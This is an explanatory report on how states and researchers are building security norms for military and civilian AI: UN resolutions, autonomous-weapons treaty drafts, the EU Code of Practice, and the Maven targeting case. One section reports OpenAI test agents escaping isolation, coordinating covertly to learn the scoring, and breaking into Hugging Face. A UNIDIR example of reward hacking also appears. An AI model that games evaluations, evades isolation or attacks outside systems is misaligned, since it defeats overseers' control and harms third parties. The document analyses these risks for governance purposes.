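# AI safety in international security norms: recent initiatives and their limits

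## What AI safety and international security norms are

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems that fail, behave in unintended ways, escape human control or are misused. International security norms are shared expectations about how states should behave in matters of weapons, war and rivalry, whether or not they are written into law. Diplomats brought the two subjects together in Geneva in 2014, when they began to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Since 2023 the discussions have widened to include military AI in general, from logistics to targeting, and the most capable civilian models. Much of this work is still preliminary. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research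 Institute's yearbook, found that many of the discussions in 2025 were about terminology and key concerns, with little work on concrete remedies.

### Safety, security and misuse

People often use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate them by intent. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is the system's resilience against deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A defence against accidents may not stop an attack, and they illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. If noise garbles the message, a checksum, which is a short number the sender computes from the text, will reveal the damage. But an eavesdropper who rewrites the message can compute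 a new checksum to match, so the sender needs cryptography and a secret key to protect against her.

Their cases are civilian, but the distinction also applies to armies. Target-recognition software trained on summer photographs might label a tractor as a rocket launcher in the first snow, which is a safety failure because no attacker caused it. It would be a security failure if an enemy planted doctored photographs in the training data to make the software overlook the enemy's tanks. One kind of failure often leads to the other. A hacker who takes over a drone can crash it into a crowd, and an attacker who learns of a predictable flaw in the software can exploit it.

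Misuse fits this scheme badly, because a general-purpose model that helps someone plan an attack may not have malfunctioned or been hacked. Lin and colleagues would keep "safety" for unintended harm, though they note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a scientific assessment commissioned by the British government, also counts malicious use. Diplomats lean towards the broad sense. When António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gathered views on military AI for a report in 2025, the challenges raised included loss of human control, malicious use and unintended escalation, according to Bruun and colleagues. Loose terms make it harder to match a remedy to a risk. Between states, though, the broad sense is practical, because a country hit by a missile cannot tell at first whether the launch was caused by a malfunction, a hacker or a deliberate order.

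### How a technical failure becomes a crisis

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are on opposite sides of a narrow sea. A feeds its radar and satellite data into a decision-support system, software that analyses the data and recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. B then launches a research rocket. The system was trained on few examples of such rockets, and it classifies the track as an incoming missile.

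A's analysts once took twenty minutes to compare a radar track with other evidence. The software does this in seconds, and A has rewritten its procedures around that speed, so the officer on duty now has four minutes to accept or reject a recommendation. She has doubts, but every screen she could consult relies on the same classification, and waiting looks more dangerous than acting, so she orders a retaliatory strike on the launch site. B sees this as an unprovoked attack. It cannot inspect A's software, and a deliberate attacker would also apologize and blame a computer error, so B fires back.

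The scenario and its numbers are invented, but officials worry about the steps in it. Contributors to Guterres's report warned that military AI could shorten the time for targeting decisions and raise the risk of miscalculation, particularly where it supports decisions to use force. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said in October 2026 that AI was spreading into early warning and reconnaissance. "The margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow," he said, including in the nuclear domain, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). He acknowledged that it is hard to say at what point people really lose control. These warnings are informed, but nobody has measured how likely such a chain of events is. Some states also expect AI to make fewer errors than people. If they are right, a better classifier would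 have recognised the rocket, and the rest of the scenario would not have followed.

Better testing might have caught the misclassification. A rule on human control might have given the officer more time. Human control means the human judgment and ability to intervene that states say must remain over the use of force. Diplomats use confidence-building measures to reduce the risk that states such as A and B misread each other. These are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or an exchange of information. B could have announced its rocket in advance, and A could have telephoned. Geiss pointed to a current example, a September 2026 proposal that the United States and China set up an alert system for AI safety issues that could threaten national security.

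### How a norm forms

A norm exists when states expect certain conduct of one another and believe that departing from it requires an excuse. It may start as a declaration by a few governments. The UN General Assembly may then adopt the wording in a resolution, armed forces may follow it or ignore it, and occasionally states turn it into a treaty. The order of these steps varies, and many declarations lead to none of them.

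Military AI went from a topic at a voluntary summit to one scheduled for UN discussion in under three years, though no state accepted a new legal duty in the process. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, outside the UN. In 2024 the same two governments sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* records that the resolution affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life cycle. The Assembly also asked the UN Secretary-General for a report, which drew on 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. After receiving the report, the Assembly voted in December 2025 to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

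In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas that describes a similar path, in which small, informal, like-minded groups settle the norms, and wider cooperation and institutions grow from them later. Chesterman objects that the rest of the world may not have time for this. He argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The taboo on chemical weapons, for example, owes much to their use in the trenches of the First World War. He grants that states sometimes act quickly without a crisis, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

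State practice can also weaken a norm before it is established. Chesterman observes that, despite fears that autonomous weapons would become normal, many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them out of sympathy for its cause against Russia. If that tolerance lasts, it will be harder to argue that states expect each other not to use these weapons.

International texts on military AI can be voluntary or legally binding. A binding instrument is a treaty, or a protocol (an additional treaty attached to an existing one), that creates legal duties for the states that join it. A party that breaks its terms breaks the law, and other parties can demand that it stop and make amends. Breaking a voluntary text has no such legal consequence. The main example for military AI is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023.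 A government that abandons it loses some standing but faces little other penalty. Diplomats sometimes call such texts "politically binding", which means that governments have made a public promise that no court will enforce. UN General Assembly resolutions are also recommendations, and support for them can change quickly. The United States voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, a shift that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration.

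A treaty binds only the states that join it, but its influence can extend beyond them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts seven new treaties on the conduct of war in three decades and says they have shaped government policy and arms makers' choices worldwide, though not every state has ratified them. The ICRC is campaigning for another such treaty, on autonomous weapons, so it has a reason to present the record of such treaties favorably.

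International humanitarian law, the binding law that governs conduct in armed conflict, already covers every attack, with or without AI. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military targets (distinction). It forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage (proportionality), and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians (precautions). States agree that this law applies to autonomous weapons, but binding standards specific to those weapons are "virtually non-existent", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Much of the diplomacy since 2014 has been about whether the general rules are enough.

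### The bodies and how they decide

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. Its committees prepare drafts by subject, and the full Assembly then acts on them, often in bulk. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* describes a day on which members considered dozens of drafts and adopted 20 from one committee by recorded vote before procedural objections halted action on the rest of that committee's drafts. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, including resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons. The Second Committee handles economic and financial questions and has taken up non-military AI as a development issue. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation within the UN between military and civilian AI. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that the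 Assembly set up in 2025 may deal only with non-military uses. But the same general-purpose model can have both civilian and military uses, such as drafting advertisements for one customer and sorting intelligence reports for another.

Committees decide by a majority of those who vote yes or no, and abstentions do not count. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that on 25 November 2026 the Second Committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and the European Union. The draft passed although fewer than half of the 183 participating delegations voted for it. In the full Assembly, the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for recommendations on peace and security. The December 2025 resolutions on autonomous weapons, passed by 164 votes to 6, and on military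 AI, passed by 167 to 5, would easily have met that requirement, but they left the states that voted no free to carry on as before.

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but only fifteen states sit on it, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a decision. Britain, the United States and South Korea each convened a formal Council meeting on AI between 2023 and 2025. South Korea's, the most recent, was an exchange of views and was not meant to produce a decision. A binding Council rule on military AI would need all five permanent members to support it or abstain, and those five include the leading developers of the technology.

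The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or Weapons Convention, is a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Since 2017 its group of governmental experts has led the talks on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so "any single country can thwart an agreement," as the Associated Press explained in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any deal is therefore likely to be limited to what the most reluctant parties will accept.

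The consensus rule affects small questions as well as large ones. In 2025 most states in the expert group wanted to drop the word "lethal" from the description of the weapons under discussion, because a system that maims people or destroys property might otherwise fall outside the rules. A few states, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it. A vote would have removed the word. Because the group needed consensus, it kept looking for an extra sentence to say that weapons without lethal effects were not excluded, according to Bruun and colleagues.

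Consensus appeals to states with large arsenals because it lets them block rules they oppose. It also has an advantage for states that want limits, since a rule adopted in Geneva has at least met no objection from the militaries it is meant to restrain. Voting in the General Assembly and consensus in Geneva produced very different results in the autumn of 2026. In New York, 163 states supported an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In Geneva, opposition from the United States, Russia and others kept the Weapons Convention's review conference from authorising treaty negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

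### Timeline, 2014 to November 2026

Bruun and colleagues record most of the steps up to the end of 2025, and Jurist the last one.

- 2014: States hold the first talks on autonomous weapons under the Weapons Convention.
- 2017: The Convention's group of governmental experts takes over the talks.
- February 2023: The Netherlands hosts the first REAIM summit on military AI.
- July 2023: The Security Council holds its first formal meeting on AI.
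- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, on advanced civilian AI.
- December 2023: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons.
- December 2024: The Assembly adopts its first resolution on military AI.
- August 2025: The Assembly sets the terms for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on civilian AI.
- December 2025: The United States votes against the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI; both pass.
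- November 2026: The Weapons Convention's parties extend their talks to 2028 without a mandate for a treaty.

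## How states and researchers sort the risks

Diplomats mostly sort AI risks by who uses the system, because that decides which committee discusses them. Researchers are more likely to sort them by what went wrong and what it led to. The categories only partly overlap, so an incident that fits one scheme well can fall outside another. Two events in 2026 illustrate this. The United States used targeting software called the Maven Smart System in its war against Iran, and AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

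### The UN's division by use

UN bodies treat autonomous weapons, other military AI, AI in nuclear command, and non-military AI as separate issues. They took up autonomous weapons first, and the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons still handles that issue.

Other military AI is a much larger category, ranging from logistics and intelligence analysis to decision-support systems that recommend targets. In 2024 the General Assembly asked António Guterres for a report on military AI that concentrated on areas other than autonomous weapons. The boundary depends on what a human does. A drone that picks and attacks its own target is an autonomous weapon, but software that proposes the same target to an officer, who approves it ten seconds later, is a decision-support system. The expert group has no mandate to discuss such systems. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence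 in the military domain and its implications* (2025) records that several states objected to this separation and wanted any discussion of military AI to include autonomous weapons.

Nuclear command covers the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. States have raised it mainly in the talks on military AI. One suggestion to Guterres was that the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva, discuss AI in relation to nuclear weapons.

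The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance cover only non-military AI, and this limit became stricter during the negotiations. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), stated only that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and does not touch military purposes. The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), extends the restriction to the two bodies' work.

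The UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), had already made the same division by excluding AI in the civilian domain. The panel may therefore study how a general-purpose model helps a criminal write malicious code, but not how an air force uses the same model to plan strikes.

Neither resolution defines "military". The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists counter-terrorism and border security among military and security applications, though in many countries the police or a civilian agency does that work. A border force's facial-recognition software could plausibly count as either military or civilian.

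### What states told the Secretary-General

Guterres's report, A/80/78, is the fullest official list of what governments hope for and fear from military AI. Its contents pages list submissions from 31 states, the European Union and 18 organisations, including the ICRC and Microsoft. That makes 50, one more than Bruun and colleagues count. The states include China, Russia, India, Israel and Britain, but not the United States. In 2024, 73 states answered a similar request for views on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that states are better able to address those weapons, or at least have more developed positions on them.

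The summary attributes most views to "several States" without naming them, so it shows the range of opinion but not how many governments hold each view. Readers have to go to the submissions in the annex for that number.

States named speed as a chief advantage of military AI and also expected greater accuracy. Some thought AI would help forces spare civilians by giving them a clearer picture of the battlefield, and could help investigators establish who was responsible for civilian deaths. Proposed uses outside combat included clearing unexploded bombs, monitoring ceasefires and checking compliance with arms control agreements.

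Besides rushed decisions, loss of human control and misuse, they named dangers such as excessive trust in the software and a widening gap between countries with the technology and those without it. The technical risks they listed were malfunctions, poor testing, poisoned data and behaviour that departs from a system's design. Several worried about cyberattacks and disinformation, AI in nuclear command, and AI helping armed groups acquire weapons of mass destruction.

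The eleven priorities that states proposed for future dialogue fall into four groups.

- **Law:** compliance with international law, especially humanitarian law; protection of human dignity and human rights; national regulation, including of private companies.
- **Understanding between states:** common definitions; transparency and confidence-building measures; continued regional dialogue.
- **Particular systems:** autonomy in the use of force; AI that directly supports combat operations; governance of data.
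- **Help for states with less technology:** international cooperation and assistance; capacity-building, including the transfer of knowledge and technology.

The list leaves out testing, technical reliability and nuclear command, although states discussed the first two elsewhere in the report. In his own conclusions, Guterres urged states that have nuclear weapons to agree that humans will make any decision on their use. The priorities concern the terms of the talks more than the failures states want to prevent, which fits the early stage of the process.

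### UNIDIR's division by cause and consequence

*AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sets out a scheme based on failures. It separates risks of the technology from risks to global security. The risks of the technology are faults in AI systems, attacks on them and mistakes in how people handle them. The risks to global security are the problems between states that these can cause or make worse.

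Puscas lists three risks of the technology:

- **Safety** covers unintended failures that stem from how developers build a system. Sometimes a system meets its instructions to the letter and defeats their purpose, which engineers call reward hacking. In one of Puscas's examples, developers reward a target-recognition system for each military truck it detects. It learns to circle a small area and report the same truck again and again.
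- **Cybersecurity** covers deliberate attacks on AI systems. An attacker may send a model many inputs, record the outputs and build a close copy to study for weaknesses. Other attacks corrupt a system's behaviour or put it out of action.
- **Human-machine interaction** covers accidents and misuse that can occur even when the software works as designed. The best-known cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

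The risks to global security are miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Miscalculation occurs when leaders or commanders act on false information from AI, such as a flawed intelligence report. Escalation can be deliberate or accidental, and decision-support software may encourage it by recommending stronger action. Proliferation includes the use of AI to develop other weapons and the spread of AI software that almost anyone can adapt. Because it counts that spread as a risk, this scheme covers the misuse of civilian models, which a strict division between safety and security leaves out.

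Puscas stresses that these risks lead to one another. In one of her scenarios, a surveillance drone is flying near a disputed border at a time of tension. Its vision system fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, and the drone strays into the neighbour's airspace. The neighbour may take this for a provocation and respond with force. The safety failure then becomes an escalation risk, so describing the incident fully requires a category from each half of the scheme.

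The taxonomy was meant to prepare for work on confidence-building measures, so Puscas defines risk mainly as whatever makes armed conflict more likely, worsens it or harms relations between states. The taxonomy has no separate heading for unlawful harm to civilians in a war already under way. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, included one in its 2020 scheme, which divided the risks of military AI into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic. Puscas cites that scheme and notes that it assesses risks from an American perspective. Her taxonomy also has no heading for loss of control. The closest match is the set of safety problems that includes reward hacking.

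A 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from civilian models and produced a similar list of risks. Its report, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists accidents, inadvertent escalation, unintentional conflict and the proliferation of weapons, and adds interference with human diplomacy. The overlap suggests that Puscas's categories of harm between states do not depend much on whether the AI was first built for military or civilian use.

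### The four risks in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-purpose AI Models, published in 2025, is a voluntary guide that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University:

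- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, such as a model that makes it easier to develop a biological weapon;
- cyber offence, meaning a model's usefulness for attacking computer systems;
- loss of control, which Bruun and colleagues explain as humans losing the ability to control, modify or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, reduce any that are unacceptable, and repeat the process until they judge all of them acceptable.

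Only the first of the Code's four risks closely matches a UNIDIR category, since Puscas includes weapons of mass destruction under proliferation. UNIDIR's cybersecurity category covers attacks on AI systems, while the Code's cyber offence risk covers attacks that use AI. The Code's four risks do not include miscalculation or escalation. The Code is written for companies, which have little influence over how governments interpret each other's movements.

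The Code's scope is also narrow. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models, the trained software that generates text or actions, but not to AI systems, the products built around models. The AI Act does not apply to military, defence or national security activities, as Austria pointed out in its submission to the United Nations report. EU industrial policy no longer keeps civilian and military AI separate. Bruun and colleagues note that the European Commission's October 2025 strategy for spreading the use of AI lists defence as one of 11 flagship sectors.

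By January 2026 most major Western developers had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI endorsed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese company had joined. The four risks are therefore closer to a common checklist for Western companies than a shared view among states.

### Sorting by rule and by stage of life

States that agree on a danger may still disagree on whether to prohibit the use that creates it, restrict that use, or permit it with safeguards. The two-tier proposal for autonomous weapons would prohibit those that cannot comply with humanitarian law and restrict the rest. Guterres's appeal on nuclear weapons is in effect a call for a prohibition, because it would rule out any launch that a machine decides. Most of the technical measures in his report are safeguards, such as testing, operator training and legal reviews of new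 weapons.

Decision-support systems have no settled place in this scheme. Governments and outside experts discussed them in Geneva in June 2026, at the informal exchange that the General Assembly ordered. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. A rule's label can also hide how strict the rule is in practice. A requirement that an officer approve every strike might work as a strict limit if she has an hour and independent evidence, but as a formality if she has ten seconds and one screen.

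Another approach sorts risks by stage of a system's life. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution lists eleven stages for military AI, from pre-design to decommissioning. In his 2025 UN report on science and technology, Guterres says the purpose is to identify points at which to intervene. Engineers can choose better training data during development and test the system before an army deploys it. Commanders can train its operators and monitor how it performs. At decommissioning, someone has to disable it securely.

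This approach assigns responsibility clearly, because each stage has an engineer, a buyer or a commander in charge of it. It is less suited to general-purpose models, because a civilian company may finish the design, training and most of the testing before any army becomes a customer, and the UN's military discussions exclude civilian AI.

### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The Maven Smart System is the US armed forces' main AI software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the targeting process. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check the labels. An operator selects a target, uses time, distance and fuel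 to compare the forces that could strike it, orders the attack from the same screen and watches the result. Claude, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic, has powered the functions that let users ask questions in ordinary language.

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. It also argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but its evidence is mostly about output. In one series of exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff, but the comparison does not show how often either group chose the wrong target.

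Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. Critics doubted that decisions made at such speed would provide much human control. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, feared that approval could become "a mere formality".

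On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. In Klare's account of a preliminary Central Command assessment, the building had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school. It then ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. Klare, writing in May, considered AI's role in the strike unclear.

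If the preliminary assessment is right, UNIDIR's scheme covers the strike well. Puscas treats poorly curated data as a possible source of safety failures, which would include the outdated map. The inadequate supervision is a problem of human-machine interaction, and the decision to attack based on a false picture of the site is a miscalculation. The taxonomy would still cover the strike if it were attributed to human error, because it has a category for mistakes that people make with AI. None of the EU Code's four risks describes the strike.

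A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered Maven, since a person orders each attack. A ban on AI in targeting would cover it, but would also remove a tool that some states expect to reduce civilian deaths. A restriction might limit how many targets one officer may review in an hour, and a safeguard might require a new check of any site whose records are several years old.

In a life-cycle classification, the outdated map is an operational problem, but Maven also caused a dispute at the procurement stage. In 2026 the Pentagon, Anthropic's largest military customer, asked the company to accept "any lawful use" of Claude and to drop contract terms that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. States were still debating limits on autonomous weapons at the time. Anthropic refused the request, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and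 Anthropic challenged the label in court.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, some AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI commissioned the organisations' detailed analysis and asked for it to cover only 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events took place, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

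For Hugging Face, this was plainly a security breach. But UNIDIR's cybersecurity category covers attacks on AI systems by people who mean harm, and here the AI was the attacker. The episode fits better under safety, because the agents pursued an evaluation's goal by means its designers had not intended, which resembles the truck example on a much larger scale. States could have put the episode under two of the headings in Guterres's report, unintended behaviour and loss of human control.

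The EU Code fits this case much better than Maven, because the agents' behaviour involved both cyber offence and some loss of control. OpenAI has signed the Code. Signatories must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. That duty applied here only if the Code covered the models OpenAI was testing.

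The break-in happened during evaluation, which many product rules do not cover. A rule that took effect only at a model's release would have come too late. Banning such tests is also an awkward remedy, because developers test for dangerous skills in order to find them before criminals do. Safeguards such as stronger isolation and closer monitoring of the tests would address the failure more directly.

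No army took part, and the known victim was a company. If the agents had instead entered a foreign defence ministry's network, the ministry's government would have had to decide quickly whether it faced an accident or an American operation. Puscas's category of escalation would then also have applied.

### Which forum could take up each case

The division by use matters most here, because it determines the mandates of the UN bodies.

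| Body | Maven in Iran | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | No, as long as a person orders each strike | No; the agents were not a weapon system |
| General Assembly talks on military AI | Yes; experts discussed Maven in June 2026 | No; the 2024 resolution excludes civilian AI |
| Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No; their mandate excludes military AI | Yes, as a subject for study or discussion |
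| EU AI Office | No; the AI Act excludes military activities | Possibly, if the Code covered the models |
| Security Council | Possible, but the United States could veto any decision | Possible, if members saw a threat to international peace |

A mandate to discuss a case does not give a forum much power over it. The United States did not attend the June exchange where experts described its software. Klare reports that Russia opposed any binding measure and that participants largely agreed only that more talks would be useful. On the civilian side, the panel could write a brief on agents that escape their tests, but the UN General Assembly requires the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue meets for at most two days a year. Neither body can compel a company to hand over records.

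Neither the civilian nor the military process covers all of Claude's role in Maven. The scientific panel may assess Claude as a civilian product but may not examine what it does in a targeting cell. Diplomats in the military talks can discuss the targeting cell, but the 2024 resolution leaves out the civilian training and testing that shaped the model. In his report for the United Nations, Guterres called the possible military use of civilian AI "a growing cause for concern" and asked states to examine the blurred line between civilian and military AI. States did not include this issue among the eleven priorities they gave him.

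## The case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the only kind of military AI for which states have both a standing forum and a detailed draft text. António Guterres, the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots and a large group of states want to turn that draft into a binding instrument. Austria, Brazil and Mexico are among the most active of these states. Supporters disagree about how much the instrument should forbid and how fast to negotiate it, but they agree that the general rules of humanitarian law leave too much to each army's judgment.

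### Why supporters want binding rules

The argument for a treaty starts with the user of an autonomous weapon, who probably does not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where" (ICRC, 2026). A soldier with a rifle chooses the person he shoots at, whereas this user chooses an area and a description of a target, which sensors and software later match to something on the ground. That makes it hard to weigh the harm to civilians before attacking, as attackers are legally expected to do. Software that can respond differently to the same input makes the result even harder to foresee. The ICRC (2021) had already based its position on the difficulty of anticipating and limiting these weapons' effects.

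In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law of war. That law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and it forbids any policy of leaving no survivors. Software may be able to recognise a rifle, but it would also have to determine whether the person holding it is about to fire or trying to surrender. The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread to armed groups, terrorists and police forces. Human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

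Better software could weaken this practical objection but not the moral one. Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and an ICRC expert objected that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

Supporters also argue that a treaty would require armies to give up less now than later. Armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A treaty concluded soon would mostly codify that practice. But the ICRC sees armies loosening the limits on where and against what they use these weapons, so a later treaty would have to take away uses they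 had come to rely on. Guterres and the ICRC's president warned in August 2026 that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", as reported in PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. States that think they are in a race, however, have less reason to accept limits.

The Weapons Convention itself offers a precedent. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them. According to United Nations figures, 111 states had joined the protocol by May 2026. The comparison is limited, though, because a blinding laser is one narrow kind of weapon, while armies can add autonomy to drones, missiles, guns and ships.

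### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters want a two-tier treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that armies cannot use lawfully and limit the rest. Bruun and colleagues found growing support for this approach in the expert group.

The fullest public version of these rules is the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced in 2024 and kept revising. The 18 December 2025 version prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. It also prohibits use where the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. States would refrain from making, buying or transferring weapons they could not use lawfully, apart from a few for training and developing countermeasures.

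Humanitarian law already forbids most of what a treaty would ban, so supporters want more specific prohibitions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want to ban outright autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people. The ICRC's proposed wording would prohibit states from developing or using an autonomous weapon whose target profile represents a person. An engineer could apply that rule by reading the weapon's specifications, without estimating the civilian harm in a future battle.

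The limits apply to every other autonomous weapon. Under the December draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission without a human, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it disables itself. The draft sets no maximum duration or area. Whoever plans the attack must set limits tight enough to anticipate and control what the weapon does.

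#### One drone under the two tiers

Suppose a commander wants to send a loitering drone over a front-line district to destroy mobile rocket launchers. The drone circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It can stay in the air for six hours, and its software recognises vehicles from above.

She first has to know whether the rules apply. They do, because the December draft covers weapons whose operator only sets the target's parameters, and she has described the target without choosing a particular launcher. They would not apply if an operator watched the drone's video, picked one launcher and told the drone when to dive.

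The drone is not prohibited if tests show that it recognises launchers reliably and the army knows in what conditions it makes mistakes. It is prohibited if its software keeps learning in flight and can add new kinds of vehicle to its target list, because nobody could anticipate what it would hit. If the army reprogrammed it to attack people carrying rifles, the ICRC's version would ban it outright, while the December draft would ban it only if the army could not follow the general rules when using it.

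The drone for hunting launchers still has to operate within limits.

- **Target:** Launchers and tanks are military objectives by nature. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to such objects, because others can change their status. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by noon.
- **Duration:** The commander knows that the roads are empty now but cannot know about the afternoon, so she cuts the flight from six hours to forty minutes.
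- **Place:** She draws a box three kilometres wide that leaves out the nearest village, and allows one strike.
- **Supervision:** An operator can call off the attack by radio, and the drone disarms itself if it loses the signal.

The limit on supervision hampers the army most, because an enemy can disarm the drone by jamming its radio link, and jamming is a major reason for wanting a weapon that works alone. The December draft allows a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism instead of remote deactivation. A timer might meet this requirement, but it would not respond to a bus turning on to the road.

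### The disputes over the draft

States adopted the December wording only provisionally, and no part of it would be final until they had agreed on everything. Bruun and colleagues attribute the arguments about definitions to states' interests in how much the rules would cover.

China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition. Most states objected that it left a loophole for weapons that only injure or destroy, and that killing is an effect of how an army uses a weapon and does not belong in a definition of the weapon itself. The ICRC suggested the extra sentence to close the loophole, and Israel and the United States initially supported it. Under the December draft, a weapon still counts if an army can use it without killing anyone. The expert group's final report of September 2026 describes the weapons as ones that can cause death. The loitering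 drone meets that description even when its target is an empty launcher, because its warhead could kill the crew. A machine that fires rubber bullets at people near a border fence might not meet it, and the ICRC worries about this kind of use outside war.

States also disagreed about whether the definition should include the verb "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted it to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. They consider identification essential to telling soldiers from civilians, and they feared that a definition without it would cover guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand, Panama and Switzerland were among the states that replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so adding the verb could only narrow the rules. For example, analysts might identify forty launchers in satellite images and send the positions to a drone, which chooses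 one and attacks it. The drone selects and engages a target but has arguably not identified it, so the rules could fail to cover it under the narrower definition.

The December draft and the September report both keep all three verbs. The report also excludes weapons when the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and timing. This exclusion addresses the worry about guided missiles more directly than the verb does.

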